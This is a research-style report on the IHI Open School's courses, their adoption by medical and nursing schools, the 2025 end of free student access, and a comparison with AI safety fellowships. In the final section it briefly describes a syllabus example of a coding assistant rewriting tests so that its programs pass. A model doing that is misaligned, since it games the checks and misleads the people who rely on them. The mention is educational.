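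According to *Creating a Quality Improvement Course for Undergraduate Medical Education*, 132 students finished all three months in the first two years and completed 110 projects. If each student worked on only one project, at least 88 of them worked alone. Working alone gives students plenty of practice, but it requires many more sponsors than group projects would. Students filled in an evaluation after each month and rated the clinical relevance highly in 70% of the 273 responses.

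### Credit at British Columbia

Students led the effort at the University of British Columbia, where their chapter offered supervised improvement projects with the Vancouver Coastal Health Authority in 2014. UBC's *Vancouver Coastal Health Authority Not for Credit Opportunity* (2014) invited business students to take part but stated that the work would not count towards their MBA. The program relied heavily on IHI, and participants had to submit their work through IHI's Practicum course, according to UBC's timeline (2014).

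By February 2017, the chapter had won elective credit for the Basic Certificate, but students still didn't have to take the courses. The only account of this change seems to be by Madigosky and colleagues, who credit the chapter's leaders with starting the effort and don't name the degrees involved. There is no sign that the university added classes to go with the certificate. The practical teaching came from the chapter and its partner in the health service.

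The University of South Carolina's medical school required every student to attend at least one meeting of its Open School chapter, which was otherwise voluntary.

### Compulsory courses and projects in Scottish nursing schools

The University of Dundee offers the clearest example of voluntary study becoming required. Its nursing students joined the local Open School chapter in 2009, alongside medical students, and their school encouraged them to take the courses. In 2010 the Scottish Government published a strategy for health care quality, at about the time the nursing school was redesigning its degree. The volunteers had rated the courses very highly, so the faculty decided to make the courses a required part of the new degree.

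From September 2011, all students of adult, mental health and child nursing had to complete 17 IHI courses over three years. The school added related lectures and tutorials and checked completion through each student's portfolio. In a survey after the first year of teaching, 86% of respondents said the courses had improved their knowledge, and 80% enjoyed learning this way. These figures come from the school's own account, *Institute for Healthcare Improvement online courses in UG curriculum* (Council of Deans of Health), which doesn't give the number of respondents. A project remained optional, and the school planned to offer one from September 2013 to final-year students with a particular interest in the subject.

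The University of Stirling made the improvement project compulsory too. James, Beattie and other nursing faculty had been adding quality improvement to the curriculum since 2008, according to *10 Steps to Integrating a Quality Improvement Practicum into Our Curriculum*. They started an Open School chapter, made the Open School courses compulsory and spent four years developing an assignment similar to IHI's Practicum. In April 2012, they heard about the Practicum itself at a conference in Paris and decided within ten minutes to use it for every student.

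The preparation took 21 months. The team persuaded the head of school and the senior nurses of three regional health boards to sign a project charter, and a working group of academics, clinical staff and students tested the materials. A trial with student volunteers followed in January 2013. The team also had to work out how visiting students could safely make changes on a ward. It relied on the students' existing placement mentors and asked for written permission from the mentors and the clinical managers.

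Between January and March 2014, 230 third-year students carried out projects in about 200 clinical areas. *Time, fear and transformation* (James, Beattie and colleagues, 2016) reports that students had seven weeks on placement and four more to write a 4,000-word report. Each had to plan a project, get agreement for it and test part of it in at least two PDSA cycles. The school gave them templates, a worked example and question sessions. By 2016, three years of students had completed about 750 projects, consistent with the "more than 600" in IHI's guide.

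James and colleagues interviewed 18 students from the first year and read the reflections in 50 assignments. Many students had been frightened, especially of seeming to criticize the staff on an unfamiliar ward. They also wanted time to settle in before choosing a topic, but had only seven weeks. By the end, most of those quoted were glad to have done the project, including one who "didn't hate it as much as I thought I would".

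By then the students had had almost two years of online modules and lectures on quality and safety, but some counted only the last few preparation sessions as relevant to the project. James and colleagues concluded that the earlier teaching had made little impression when students had no ward where they could apply it. They were evaluating their own program and already believed that people learn improvement by doing it, but the finding is more credible because it reflects badly on courses they had made compulsory. A school that requires only the certificate would be relying on the part of Stirling's program that made little impression on students.

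### A condition of progress in Qatar

In residency, an accreditor's requirements can prompt a program to adopt the courses. The internal medicine program at Hamad Medical Corporation in Qatar has more than 200 residents and is accredited by the ACGME's international arm, which requires programs to teach quality improvement (QI) methods. Residents must show that they understand QI to progress, and the program counts completing six IHI courses as one measure of this. They have two years to finish the five QI courses from the certificate and a more advanced one on spreading an improvement beyond the place that first tested it.

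The program also teaches the subject itself. Zahid, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Science of quality improvement*, describe an introduction for new residents, a two-day workshop held twice a year and a monthly session on residents' projects. Residents also have regular one-hour classes, during which senior physicians take over patient care. A typical project involves about five residents. All the residents who started in 2019 completed the IHI courses, and more than 90% attended the workshop and took part in a project within two years.

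Zahid and colleagues, who work at Hamad, measure the curriculum's success by how many residents complete each part, which doesn't show how well residents understand the material.

Other residencies also use the courses as preparation. At Boston Medical Center, all residents take a selection of them in their first year, and internal medicine residents join a quality or safety project in their second. Those who want more can earn the certificate and spend three weeks at a veterans' hospital with protected time for improvement work. *Using QI Methodology to Improve a Program’s QI Curriculum* describes a three-year program that began in 2014–15. First-year residents take IHI modules, attend seven to ten 50-minute workshops and try to improve something in their own practice. Over the next two years they lead group projects, and each resident carries out a root cause analysis of a real event.

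### Four hundred students at once

King's College London moved quickly and ran into problems. During a review of its medical curriculum, the school worked with IHI to design a module based on the Practicum. A small pilot had shown both promise and problems, but the organizers focused more on the promise. In 2016 the school introduced the module for penultimate-year students. A cohort of 400 had six months to carry out improvement projects in hospitals and general practices. The school set aside three or four hours a week for the work and specified at least four tutorials with a supervisor.

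McKee, Sethi and colleagues studied the first two years in *Scholarship, teaching practice and educational responsibility* (2021), using focus groups and interviews with 70 students and interviews with faculty and supervisors. Some projects led to significant improvements in care, and students presented them at conferences. Other students struggled to find a workable project or to reach their supervisor. Many moved to another site before finishing and had to miss classes to travel back for data. The school had told students it would assess what they learned about the method, but one student's feedback included a complaint that the project hadn't shown positive results.

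Supervisors spent far more time on the module than the school had specified, and their job plans included no time for it. Some had little or no experience of quality improvement. King's later began teaching the method in earlier years and training the supervisors. McKee and colleagues, several of whom worked at the school, concluded that it could have foreseen many of the problems by reading published studies first. Stirling had also put a whole year group through projects, but only after building up the teaching over years and changing its plans in response to a trial.

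### Required use since 2024

*Interprofessional Team Performance in Pediatric Settings* (Napolitano, Buzalko and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching from 2016 to 2018, when third-year medical students in Nebraska had to complete six IHI courses at the start of their pediatrics placement. The college had begun assigning the modules as part of an effort to bring health systems science into clinical placements, and the placement added separate training in teamwork. Students then observed a hospital team and wrote about problems such as poor communication or resistance to change, using questions based on one of the IHI courses. The certificate was optional in the more recent clinic projects that Stanley and colleagues described.

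The best evidence that schools were still requiring the courses comes from IHI's announcements. When IHI ended free student accounts in May 2025, it told learners that if their college still required the courses, they should tell their instructor that the school had to buy a group subscription. The subscription cost $25 per user for a year when IHI introduced it.

IHI has also done more to help faculty assign the courses. In August 2024 it announced sessions to get teachers started before the academic year. The group subscription includes slides, assignments, exams and reports on learners' progress. In November 2025 IHI replaced its courses for residency faculty, which include one on designing educational experiences in improvement.

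None of this shows how many schools require the courses. Surveys of medical schools have asked whether they teach patient safety or quality improvement, but apparently not whose materials they use. Schools that assign the courses have to buy a subscription, so IHI could now produce a much better count than "more than 1,000" by asking each subscriber whether the courses are compulsory and what teaching goes with them.

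## Who paid for free access, and why did it end in 2025?

Foundation grants and subscriptions bought by health professionals and hospitals supported free courses for students, residents and faculty. IHI ended free student accounts on 1 May 2025, citing rising technology and infrastructure costs. It now charges universities and residency programs $25 per user for a year. IHI's financial accounts show only a modest rise in technology costs, but they don't separate the Open School from IHI's other courses, so the cost of free access is unknown.

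### How the free model worked

In a guide to its tax filings, IHI (2023) lists the Open School among the programs foundations supported and counts "non-student subscriptions to the Open School" as a source of revenue. The guide gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much of the cost of students' free access the subscriptions covered. IHI also kept its own fund for new programs that had no outside money.

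An older, undated IHI offer listed a price of $349 a year for individual professionals. The price included continuing education credits, which free student accounts did not. This let IHI charge licensed professionals, who needed the credits, for lessons that students took for free.

Some universities paid too, even though their students could open free accounts. In 2024 the smallest group plan for universities cost $4,999 for 50 people and included the whole catalog. Free accounts, at least by the end, covered only the 13 certificate courses. IHI's group subscriptions also came with ready-made teaching materials. IHI required students to confirm that they were enrolled in a degree or residency program, and could ask for proof.

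### From free accounts to $25 a user

IHI began telling universities about the change in fall 2024. It replaced its group plan for universities with a 12-month subscription at $25 per user. For schools that were already paying, this was a large price cut from the 2024 rates that IHI had advertised:

| Users | Price in 2024 | Price at $25 per user | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4,999 | $1,250 | 75% |
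| 100 | $7,499 | $2,500 | 67% |
| 250 | $12,499 | $6,250 | 50% |
| 500 | $18,999 | $12,500 | 34% |

The new plan cost schools less but covered only the certificate courses. IHI told existing subscribers in *Introducing a New Group Subscription for Institutions of Higher Learning* that they would keep the full catalog until their renewal date.

IHI says it introduced the plan after listening to its "higher learning customers". If that means schools with paid subscriptions, those were the customers who stood to save money. IHI doesn't report what it heard from students or from schools that used free accounts.

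The notice to learners on IHI's updates page is dated 1 April 2025, although other IHI pages may have carried the news earlier. Students had to finish their courses by 30 April, and IHI refused all requests for extensions. Someone halfway through the certificate would have had about nine hours of lessons left, which is manageable in a month but awkward just before final exams. Students could still download certificates they had earned, but they needed a paid subscription to reread the lessons. The closing date was the first day of IHI's financial year, so IHI may have chosen it to suit the budget.

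### Did the costs rise?

IHI said it had kept the courses free to students for 17 years, but that rising technology and infrastructure costs had made the Open School "challenging to sustain".

IHI's audited accounts allow a partial check. They give technology costs for "courses and other programs", which presumably include the Open School along with in-person training and other events. The figures below come from IHI's *Financial Statements, April 30, 2022 and 2021* and *Financial Statements, April 30, 2024 and 2023*.

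| Year to April | Technology, courses and other programs | All spending, courses and other programs | Technology, all of IHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $249,058 | $7.58 million | $1.60 million |
| 2022 | $271,953 | $5.86 million | $1.64 million |
| 2023 | $268,423 | $9.45 million | $1.81 million |
| 2024 | $283,844 | $9.78 million | $1.84 million |

Technology costs for courses and other programs rose by about $35,000, or 14%, in three years, which was less than the rise in US consumer prices. In the last of those years, technology made up only about 3% of spending on these programs. Total spending on them grew by $2.2 million, but more than half of the increase went to meetings and travel, which had almost stopped during the pandemic.

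The technology line probably leaves out part of what the Open School cost. People have to update the courses and answer learners' questions, and their pay would appear under salaries, which were $5.7 million for the category in 2024. IHI had also upgraded the Open School to meet an accessibility standard. IHI records much of the cost of developing software as an asset and spreads it over three years. The software on its books, which includes its website and learning management system, grew by about $450,000 in the year to April 2024, roughly three times the previous year's increase. This fits IHI's explanation better, though the accounts don't show how much of this spending went into the Open School.

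The courses category as a whole roughly broke even. IHI's *Form 990* (2024), its tax filing for the year to April 2023, reports that these programs brought in $9.63 million and cost $9.45 million, before general overheads. Free accounts would have added costs without bringing in fees.

IHI could probably have afforded to keep the accounts free for several more years if that had been a high enough priority. In April 2024 it had net assets of $128 million, most of them in an endowment that its board had set aside, and its operating income for the year had exceeded its spending by $1.8 million. It had also used an unrestricted donation to start a fund for work that its managers considered essential, and that fund was worth $12.4 million by then.

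IHI still had reasons to end free access. A single donation is a poor way to pay for a permanent service, and foundations may have stopped supporting the Open School, since IHI's description of it in its 2024 accounts names no funder. IHI also seems to have cut its spending around the time it ended free accounts. ProPublica's *Institute For Healthcare Improvement* lists expenses of $72.9 million for the year to April 2024, while Impala's *INSTITUTE FOR HEALTHCARE IMPROVEMENT* gives an operating budget of around $58.4 million for 2025. If the two figures are comparable, spending fell by about a fifth.

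At the new fee of $25, about 11,350 users would cover the entire $283,844 technology cost, including whatever part of it IHI spent on other programs. That is 76 classes of 150 students, or one such class at only about 5% of the 1,500 or more institutions that IHI says use the courses. Covering staff costs as well would take many more users.

### What schools and students pay now

The price for universities and residency programs was still $25 in November 2026. Their plan lasts 12 months and includes no continuing education credits. It now covers 14 courses: the 13 for the certificate and one that IHI added in June. In May 2026, IHI required at least ten users per order and asked buyers to certify that they were a school or residency program. The minimum isn't in IHI's November terms, but it may still apply.

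A school that puts a class of 150 students through the certificate in one year would pay

150 × $25 = $3,750.

That is about $1.40 per student for each hour of lessons, which is cheap compared with the cost of a teacher. But because of the 12-month limit, schools that spread the courses out pay more. A school that taught them over three years, as the University of Dundee's nursing school did, would need 450 subscriptions at a time for 150 students in each year, and would pay $11,250 a year.

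Students whose schools don't subscribe have to pay for themselves, and IHI lists no individual plan for students. In July 2025, IHI charged individuals $399 for a year's access to the full catalog, 16 times what a university paid per user for the certificate courses. It also sold the patient safety courses for $249 and the quality improvement courses for $210. Buying both sets would have cost $459 and left out three of the 13 courses that the certificate requires. IHI also sells some courses individually, which may suit a student who needs only one or two.

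IHI says scholarships "may be available in cases of financial hardship", but doesn't explain who qualifies or how much they cover. Its accounts include a $5 million scholarship fund for mentoring "emerging leaders", but nothing in them connects the fund to Open School subscriptions.

Students could pay much less as a group. Ten subscriptions at the university rate cost $250 in total, less than one individual subscription at the 2025 price, so a chapter with ten interested members could get them all through the certificate for $25 each. However, the school or residency program has to certify its status, so the students would probably need a faculty adviser or administrator to place the order.

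### Who gained and who lost

Schools that subscribe get more than free accounts gave them, including teaching materials and progress reports that save teachers from collecting certificates. In 2024, a school that wanted teaching materials from IHI had to spend at least $4,999 on a group plan. If a school pays the new fee, its students may notice little difference.

Schools that had assigned the free courses had to start paying or find other material, and their choices could show how much they relied on IHI. IHI doesn't seem to have published how many schools subscribed or how many students lost free accounts.

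The students most likely to lose out are the ones IHI created the Open School for, at schools that teach little about patient safety. These schools are probably less likely than others to buy courses on the subject. Their students could previously study it without anyone's permission, but now they need either $399 or a school willing to subscribe.

The end of free access matters most in poorer countries. By 2024, according to IHI, people had started more than 1,000 chapters in over 100 countries. IHI advertises one price for its university plan and lists no discount for schools in low-income countries, where even $25 per student can be a serious expense. It offers 13 courses in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but many students who could take them in their own language may be unable to pay.

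The World Health Organization's 2009 curriculum guide is still free and covers many of the same patient-safety topics, but it is written for teachers, and a student working through it alone would get no certificate. IHI once offered three free sample courses, on leadership, patient safety and the Model for Improvement, but it is unclear whether it still does.

Other organizations can arrange access. ACQUIRE's *QI-PS Theory Leadership Training 2025* reports that 928 health workers from 95 institutions, in Africa and beyond, completed its six-week program that year. They took 13 modules and earned IHI's Basic Certificate. ACQUIRE calls the program a partnership with IHI but doesn't explain who paid or whether IHI waived its fee. Access for 928 people would have cost $23,200 at the university rate and more than $370,000 at the individual rate. ACQUIRE didn't charge earlier participants. Its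 program is for people already working in health care, so it may not help a nursing student whose university has no subscription.

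## Did the Open School cause schools to teach the subject, or take the place of their teaching?

The Open School probably helped some schools start teaching patient safety and quality improvement earlier than they otherwise would have. It is unlikely to be the main reason the subjects spread, because accreditors and many medical schools were already moving toward them before 2008. Some schools left part of the teaching to IHI's courses, but there seems to be no documented case of a school cutting its own teaching, or giving up plans for it, because the courses existed. Nobody seems to have compared schools that used the program with schools that didn't.

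### Three outcomes that can look alike

A nursing school that requires every student to earn the Basic Certificate in their own time, and teaches nothing else on the subject, has outsourced its teaching. If the school would otherwise have taught nothing, IHI's courses gave its students 17.75 hours of teaching they would have missed. If it would otherwise have found a teacher and run a six-hour course, the certificate is also a substitute. The students then spend almost three times as long on the subject, but they lose the teacher who could have told them what was wrong with their aims. The school's timetable is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the certificate replaced a course.

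| Outcome | What the school does | What it would have done without the Open School |
|---|---|---|
| Integration prompted by the Open School | Teaches the subject itself, with its own time, teachers and assessment | Taught less of it, or started later |
| Outsourcing | Requires the subject but leaves the teaching to IHI's courses | Anything from no teaching to a full course |
| Substitution | Teaches less of the subject itself than it otherwise would | Taught more of it |

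A school's own teaching can grow even if IHI's courses replace some of it, so measuring their effect requires a comparison with similar schools that didn't use them. Suppose that schools using the courses increased their own required teaching from four hours to seven over five years, while the comparison schools went from four hours to nine. The schools using the courses would be teaching more than before, but probably two hours less than they would have without IHI. If the comparison schools had reached only five hours, the same increase would suggest that the courses had added two hours.

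Records from inside a school, such as curriculum committee minutes, would also help. They might show that the faculty dropped a planned course once they found IHI's, or approved one only because the material was free. The published accounts of how schools adopted the courses mostly come from people who ran the programs, and they rarely discuss what the school would have done without them.

### How the Open School could have pushed schools

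The trade article *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* said that medical students had learned little about quality and safety, and credited the Open School with changing that. It appeared when the program had about 22,000 registered students, and its evidence was an interview with the program's director and examples of students' projects. This is weak evidence about what schools teach, but there are plausible ways the program could have had this effect.

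The Open School made it easy for schools to start teaching patient safety. Madigosky and colleagues passed on advice from experienced faculty to try one course or a small group of students, even before feeling ready, and expand if it went well. In 2017 faculty could also take every course for free, so they could review the material before asking anyone to approve it.

The program also gave schools a way to train teachers, who were in short supply. The 2017 guide listed seven IHI courses for people who teach residents, and East Carolina University required its faculty fellows to earn the same Basic Certificate as students. Training teachers may be the most lasting help, because a school that has them can keep teaching the subject after it stops using IHI's courses.

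Student chapters also lobbied for more quality and safety teaching, and at British Columbia they won elective credit for the certificate. Nursing students at Pennsylvania State University who had taken Open School courses in a leadership class suggested adding another IHI course, on leadership and organizing, to their practicum the following semester. In both cases, though, students won a bigger role for IHI's courses rather than more teaching by the school itself. Kurapati's elective at Loyola came closer to that, since a hospital physician had agreed to teach it.

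Nursing faculty at the University of Dundee made the Open School's courses compulsory after volunteers rated them highly. This is the best example of the Open School changing what a school required, but Dundee was already redesigning its degree and might have added the subject anyway, with other materials or a few years later.

Success stories like these also come from a biased sample. IHI wrote its guide with faculty who were using the courses, so schools that tried the courses and dropped them were unlikely to appear in it. Chapters usually had a faculty adviser, who may already have wanted the school to teach more about safety. If the school later added a course, the adviser might have been responsible for both the chapter and the course.

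### Other reasons schools began teaching it

In 1999, nine years before the Open School opened, the ACGME adopted six core competencies for residents. American Medical News described two of them, "practice-based learning and improvement" and "systems-based practice", as essentially equivalent to quality improvement and patient safety. Experts told the newspaper that by 2010 residency programs were further ahead than medical schools in teaching these subjects.

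The ACGME's rules continued to prompt new teaching in at least one department after the Open School opened. In *Engaging Learners Through Modules in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety*, Stewart, Lye and colleagues (2016) describe four short modules for pediatric residents at Baylor College of Medicine. They say they developed the curriculum to meet the ACGME's requirement that all residents take part in quality and safety programs. IHI's courses were free to residents at the time, and Baylor had been using some of them to teach medical students since 2011, but the pediatricians still wrote their own.

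Medical schools had also started teaching patient safety before the launch, when two-thirds of them reported some required coverage. Kane and colleagues searched course records and found growth in those years too. The share of clerkship directors reporting a safety curriculum later rose between 2006 and 2012, but the Open School could not have had much effect in the first two of those six years.

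The University of Missouri's medical school shows how a school could come to teach patient safety without the Open School. *A Complex Adaptive Systems Approach to Health Professions Education Transformation* traces Missouri's teaching to a group of enthusiasts who took up key positions in the early 2000s. One interviewee said that only a few clinical leaders knew how to use improvement tools properly in 2002. After about six years of training, almost 60 medical faculty did. American Medical News reprinted a Missouri lesson plan from 2004 in which trainees investigate a fatal medication overdose given to an infant. The errors began when a phone call distracted the resident writing the order. IHI teaches this kind of root cause analysis, and Missouri was using it four years before the Open School opened.

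The AAMC, which represents medical schools, was another influence. In 2009 it held the first of its annual meetings to help educators add quality and safety to their curricula, and 43 schools sent representatives. It later listed the activities that graduates should be able to carry out on their first day of residency. *Integrating patient safety education into early medical education*, an account of new teaching built around a simulated operation on a cadaver, quotes the thirteenth item, that graduates should "identify system failures and contribute to a culture of safety and improvement".

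These influences make it hard to infer anything from the fact that a school both used IHI's courses and taught the subject. An accreditor's rule can lead to both. Hamad Medical Corporation's residency program in Qatar had to teach quality improvement methods to satisfy its accreditor, and it used six IHI courses for part of that teaching. The courses affect how such a program teaches the subject, and perhaps how soon, but not whether it does.

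IHI understood this and used the rules to promote its courses. Madigosky and colleagues advised teachers to compare accreditors' requirements with IHI's course summaries and show administrators which gaps the courses could fill. IHI now publishes tables that match its courses to the ACGME's competencies and to the AACN Essentials, the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's framework for nursing degrees. IHI cautions that it didn't design the individual courses as one-to-one matches, so a residency director could use the tables to choose material but not to prove that residents had met a requirement.

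The course on adapting care to a patient's circumstances, which IHI added to group subscriptions in June 2026, is a more direct example. When IHI announced the course, it pointed out that the AAMC, the ACGME and the association of osteopathic medical colleges had just included this skill in a new list of competencies for medical students. IHI doesn't say it wrote the course because of the list, but it used the list to explain the course's value to schools. So the Open School has followed formal standards and has also tried to change what schools teach.

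A rule gives a school a reason to teach patient safety, and free material makes it easier to comply. Trained teachers were scarce, so some schools would probably have started later without IHI's courses, even if they would eventually have taught the subject anyway.

### When the courses stand in for a teacher

Madigosky and colleagues call a stand-alone requirement "a good place to start" for academic programs short of time or money, though they acknowledge that students learn in less depth this way.

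The word "start" implies that these schools will do more later, but the arrangement gives them less reason to. Once every student has handed in a certificate, a dean can show an accreditor that the school covers the subject, so finding a teacher and clearing 20 hours in the timetable becomes less urgent. Nobody seems to have checked how many schools that began with a stand-alone requirement later added classes or projects.

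IHI's *Open School for Higher Learning & Residency Programs* describes the curriculum as designed to "complement classroom learning and clinical experiences". But a busy school can buy the subscription and collect the certificates without teaching the subject in class.

Vineet Arora, the University of Chicago assistant dean who advised its chapter, told O'Reilly in 2009 that the program "takes the edge off of us a little bit" and also inspires the faculty to press on and plan what to do next. Her comment is the closest thing to a school official describing this relief.

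The first half of Arora's comment is consistent with the Open School taking the place of schools' own teaching. If keen students are asking for more teaching on safety, an outside program can satisfy them without the faculty adding anything, and these are the students most likely to lobby for a new course. She was praising the program and had no obvious reason to suggest that it relieved faculty of teaching the subject, which makes this part of her comment more believable.

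The second half points towards integration. Students who choose to study safety in their spare time show the faculty there is demand for it, and O'Reilly reports that Arora thought the program could encourage medical schools to offer more. Arora also introduced the Open School as something students could use "in addition to the formal coursework" at Chicago. She may have meant only that IHI's courses would help students while the faculty worked out what to teach. Neither O'Reilly's article nor the one that followed a year later covers what the faculty did next, so we can't tell from them whether this delayed the school's own teaching.

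In the later article, Caitlin Schaninger, who had helped found the chapter, could recall no dedicated teaching for her whole class. She thought every doctor needed these skills and that the training shouldn't be optional. So the Open School had taken some pressure off the faculty while reaching only the students who volunteered. But most of her degree came before the chapter existed, so her experience can't show that Chicago taught less because of it.

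Baylor required a second-year course on patient safety. Shah and colleagues report that the Open School chapter also offered lunchtime workshops and optional electives for students in the early years. The chapter's work didn't lead the school to drop its required course, but Baylor might have done more of the teaching itself without IHI modules to assign.

### The end of free accounts as a test

How schools that had been assigning the courses responded when IHI ended free student accounts in May 2025 is evidence of how they had been using them. The most alarming response, though, isn't the one that suggests the courses had taken the place of schools' own teaching.

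| The school's response | What it suggests about the free courses |
|---|---|
| Pays for a subscription | The school values the courses, but the price is too low to show what it would teach without them |
| Replaces them with its own teaching | It was able to teach the material itself, so the courses may have been a substitute |
| Drops the material | The courses were probably adding something the school wouldn't have taught |
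| Keeps its own classes and projects and loses only the online part | The school had integrated the subject |

A school that drops the material leaves its students worse off, but it also shows that the free courses probably weren't keeping it from teaching the subject itself. This is only a rough guide to what the school would have done in 2009, because by 2025 it might have had more trained faculty or other free material to switch to.

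IHI's notice about the change included advice for students whose colleges still required the courses but had no subscription, so IHI evidently expected some schools to be unprepared even after months of warning. In 2026, IHI's FAQ still includes a question for students whose college or residency program requires the Open School. Both pages confirm that some schools relied on the courses, but they don't show how many.

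The 2025 change was also IHI's second cut to free access. In a notice from around August 2023, IHI said that faculty, deans and administrators were no longer eligible for free subscriptions and that students could take only the 13 certificate courses for free. Teachers now had to pay to look through a course before assigning it, which made it more expensive to start using the program. Schools that assigned more advanced courses may have paid or left then, and a study of the withdrawal that began in 2025 would miss them.

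Course documents show what happened at two institutions. College of the Mainland, in Texas, offers a one-credit leadership practicum for registered nurses studying for a bachelor's degree. Its spring 2025 syllabus, *Leadership & Management Practicum* (2025), based 20% of the grade on four IHI courses, which covered quality improvement, teamwork, care for older adults and anti-racism. Each took about an hour. Students had unlimited attempts to score 80% and uploaded a screenshot of the result. The assignment was due on 9 March, well before the free accounts ended.

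The summer version of the syllabus, *Leadership & Management Practicum* (2025), drops the IHI courses and gives their 20% of the grade to a three-to-five-minute video in which students explain how AI could streamline work where they are employed. All the other graded assignments kept their weight. In one of them, worth 25%, students compare data on nursing care at their placement with national benchmarks and suggest improvements. The college therefore kept its own teaching on quality but lost about four hours of IHI's, and it didn't add a class to this practicum to cover the missing topics.

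The timing fits the withdrawal, but the syllabus gives no reason for the change. The summer term also had a different instructor and lasted ten weeks instead of 16. Two of the four courses, on older adults and anti-racism, had not been included in the free student version since 2023, although the spring syllabus still listed registration as free. IHI's $25 plan didn't include those two courses either, so the college couldn't have kept the same assignment at that price. If the withdrawal was the reason, the free courses seem to have added material, since the college replaced them with an assignment on something else. College of the Mainland also counted IHI modules for 15% of the grade in another nursing course, but it is unclear what happened to that assignment.

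CMH, a hospital with several residency programs, kept its requirement. CMH's *Quality Improvement & Patient Safety (QIPS) Curriculum* (2024), which covered the year before the change, required new residents to complete IHI's courses for the Basic Certificate. The next edition, CMH's *Quality Improvement & Patient Safety (QIPS) Curriculum* (2025), requires all 13 before they start work and still directs them to "free" courses. CMH may have written this before the free accounts ended, or missed the news. Most US medical students find out in March where they will train, so residents starting in summer 2025 could have finished the courses before the free accounts ended. The following year's residents couldn't have taken them for free.

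Besides earning certificates, CMH residents attend a root cause analysis lab, take part in a mock investigation and complete the improvement projects their specialty requires. They must also log at least two other quality or safety activities a year, such as joining the investigation of a real event or sitting on a hospital committee. CMH outsources the introduction but has built the rest into its own training, so losing the free courses would affect only a small part of its program. CMH says it teaches the subject because the ACGME and the public expect it.

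Two institutions are too few to show what most schools did. IHI could find out by comparing the schools its former free users named with its list of subscribers, then asking the schools that didn't subscribe what they teach now.

### A study that could settle it

No published study seems to compare what schools with and without Open School chapters taught, or what the same schools taught before and after adopting the courses. The controlled studies compare students instead. Tartaglia and Walker tested students who took an elective against classmates who didn't, and *Implementation and evaluation of an elective quality improvement curriculum for preclinical students* also used a control group. Such studies can show whether students learned from a program, but not whether their school would have taught the same material without IHI.

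A historical study would need the year each school started a chapter or first assigned the courses, and records of its curriculum from several years before and after. The main measure should be the hours of required teaching the school itself provided, with time on IHI's courses counted separately. Otherwise, a school that replaced a two-hour lecture with two hours of IHI lessons would appear not to have changed. Researchers would compare the growth in each school's own teaching hours with that at similar schools that hadn't yet adopted the courses. They would also check whether the adopters' hours had been growing faster before adoption, which would suggest that an enthusiastic faculty was behind both the adoption and the added teaching.

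Old course records may be too incomplete to answer this question, and the AAMC restricts access to its detailed data. Researchers could interview former curriculum committee members, but few will be able to say reliably what they would have done 15 years ago without the Open School.

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. IHI could invite schools without a subscription to apply for three years of free access, give it to a random half and offer it to the others afterward. Researchers would record how much each school taught the subject itself every year, and again a year after the free access ended. If schools with free access taught more than the schools still waiting, the courses would have encouraged them to teach the subject, and if they taught less, the courses would have replaced some of their teaching.

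The trial would have to be large. Suppose that half of the waiting schools provide at least ten hours of their own required teaching by the end, and that free access raises this to 65%. Researchers would need about 170 schools in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 150 students per school, the free subscriptions would be worth

170 × 150 × $25 = $637,500 a year

at IHI's current price, although the extra accounts would probably cost IHI much less than that to provide.

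In the United States, such a trial would come too late to show what the Open School did in its first years, because many schools now have their own patient-safety teaching and most residency programs have to offer some. It would be more informative in countries where few schools teach patient safety, because schools there are closer to where American schools were in 2008.

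## How does the Open School compare with extracurricular AI safety fellowships?

The nearest equivalent to the Open School in computing is the introductory AI safety course that student groups and nonprofits run outside the degree. But IHI wanted every nurse and doctor to know the basics of patient safety, while most AI safety programs look for people who will work on the subject full-time. Universities have begun to teach AI safety themselves, mainly in electives. Extracurricular programs may have encouraged this, but there is little direct evidence, and there seems to be no documented case of a university teaching less AI safety because of them.

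AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of very capable systems.

### Reading groups and research placements

Organizers use the word "fellowship" for both a weekly reading group and a full-time research placement. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week, student-run reading group. Students meet in small sections with an experienced teaching assistant and have no work between meetings. The spring 2026 syllabus covers how neural networks learn, then forecasts of AI progress, and then what happens when developers specify a goal badly. For example, a coding assistant trained to make programs pass their tests might learn to rewrite the tests.

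Harvard's student group, AISST, also runs an introductory fellowship. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, past fellows have mostly been Harvard students, from undergraduates to postdocs. The group recommends a separate fellowship to people interested in policy.

BlueDot Impact, which relies on philanthropic funding, offers free online courses to people at any stage of their careers. Most participants start with a course on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. The course takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. Participants can then specialize in technical AI safety, government policy or biosecurity.

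A placement with MATS, an independent research program, is more like a job. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes 120 fellows working 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, each on a research project. They meet for at least an hour a week with a mentor from an organization such as the AI company Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of recent applicants got it. GovAI, a research center on AI policy, runs a three-month full-time fellowship. SPAR, a research training program run by the nonprofit Kairos, also pairs participants with mentors.

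The reading groups and BlueDot's courses are most like the Open School, because they teach beginners the basics. A MATS placement is more like the six months that Duke's scholars spent on a hospital improvement project, except that MATS fellows work full-time and receive a stipend.

### What the programs publish

The table gives each organization's own figures for 2025 or 2026, with a dash where there seems to be no public figure. None of these organizations seems to have published how many of its participants finished in those years.

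| Program | Applications | People admitted | Hours per person | Participant pays | Stipend | Alumni now working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHI Open School, Basic Certificate | None needed | — | 17.75 | $25 through a school, $399 alone | None | — |
| BlueDot Impact, one course | — | — | 25–40 | Nothing | — | — |
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | More than 500 (expected) | — | — | — | — |
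| MATS, summer 2026 | — | 120 | 400–480 | Nothing | $15,000 | 75% of those before 2026 |
| GovAI fellowship, 2025 | — | 74 | About 500 | — | — | — |

The SPAR figures come from Kairos (2026), and the number of GovAI fellows from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. GovAI's hours are based on an assumed 40-hour week. In addition to the stipend, MATS provided housing, meals, travel and a $12,000 computing budget that summer.

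BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that more than 10,000 people have taken its courses since 2022. That total has roughly doubled since 2025, when BlueDot's *Course portfolio vision* put it at about 5,000. The Open School grew faster at the start, with 9,000 students and residents finishing at least one course in its first two years. BlueDot describes its 10,000 as people "trained" but doesn't say how many finished.

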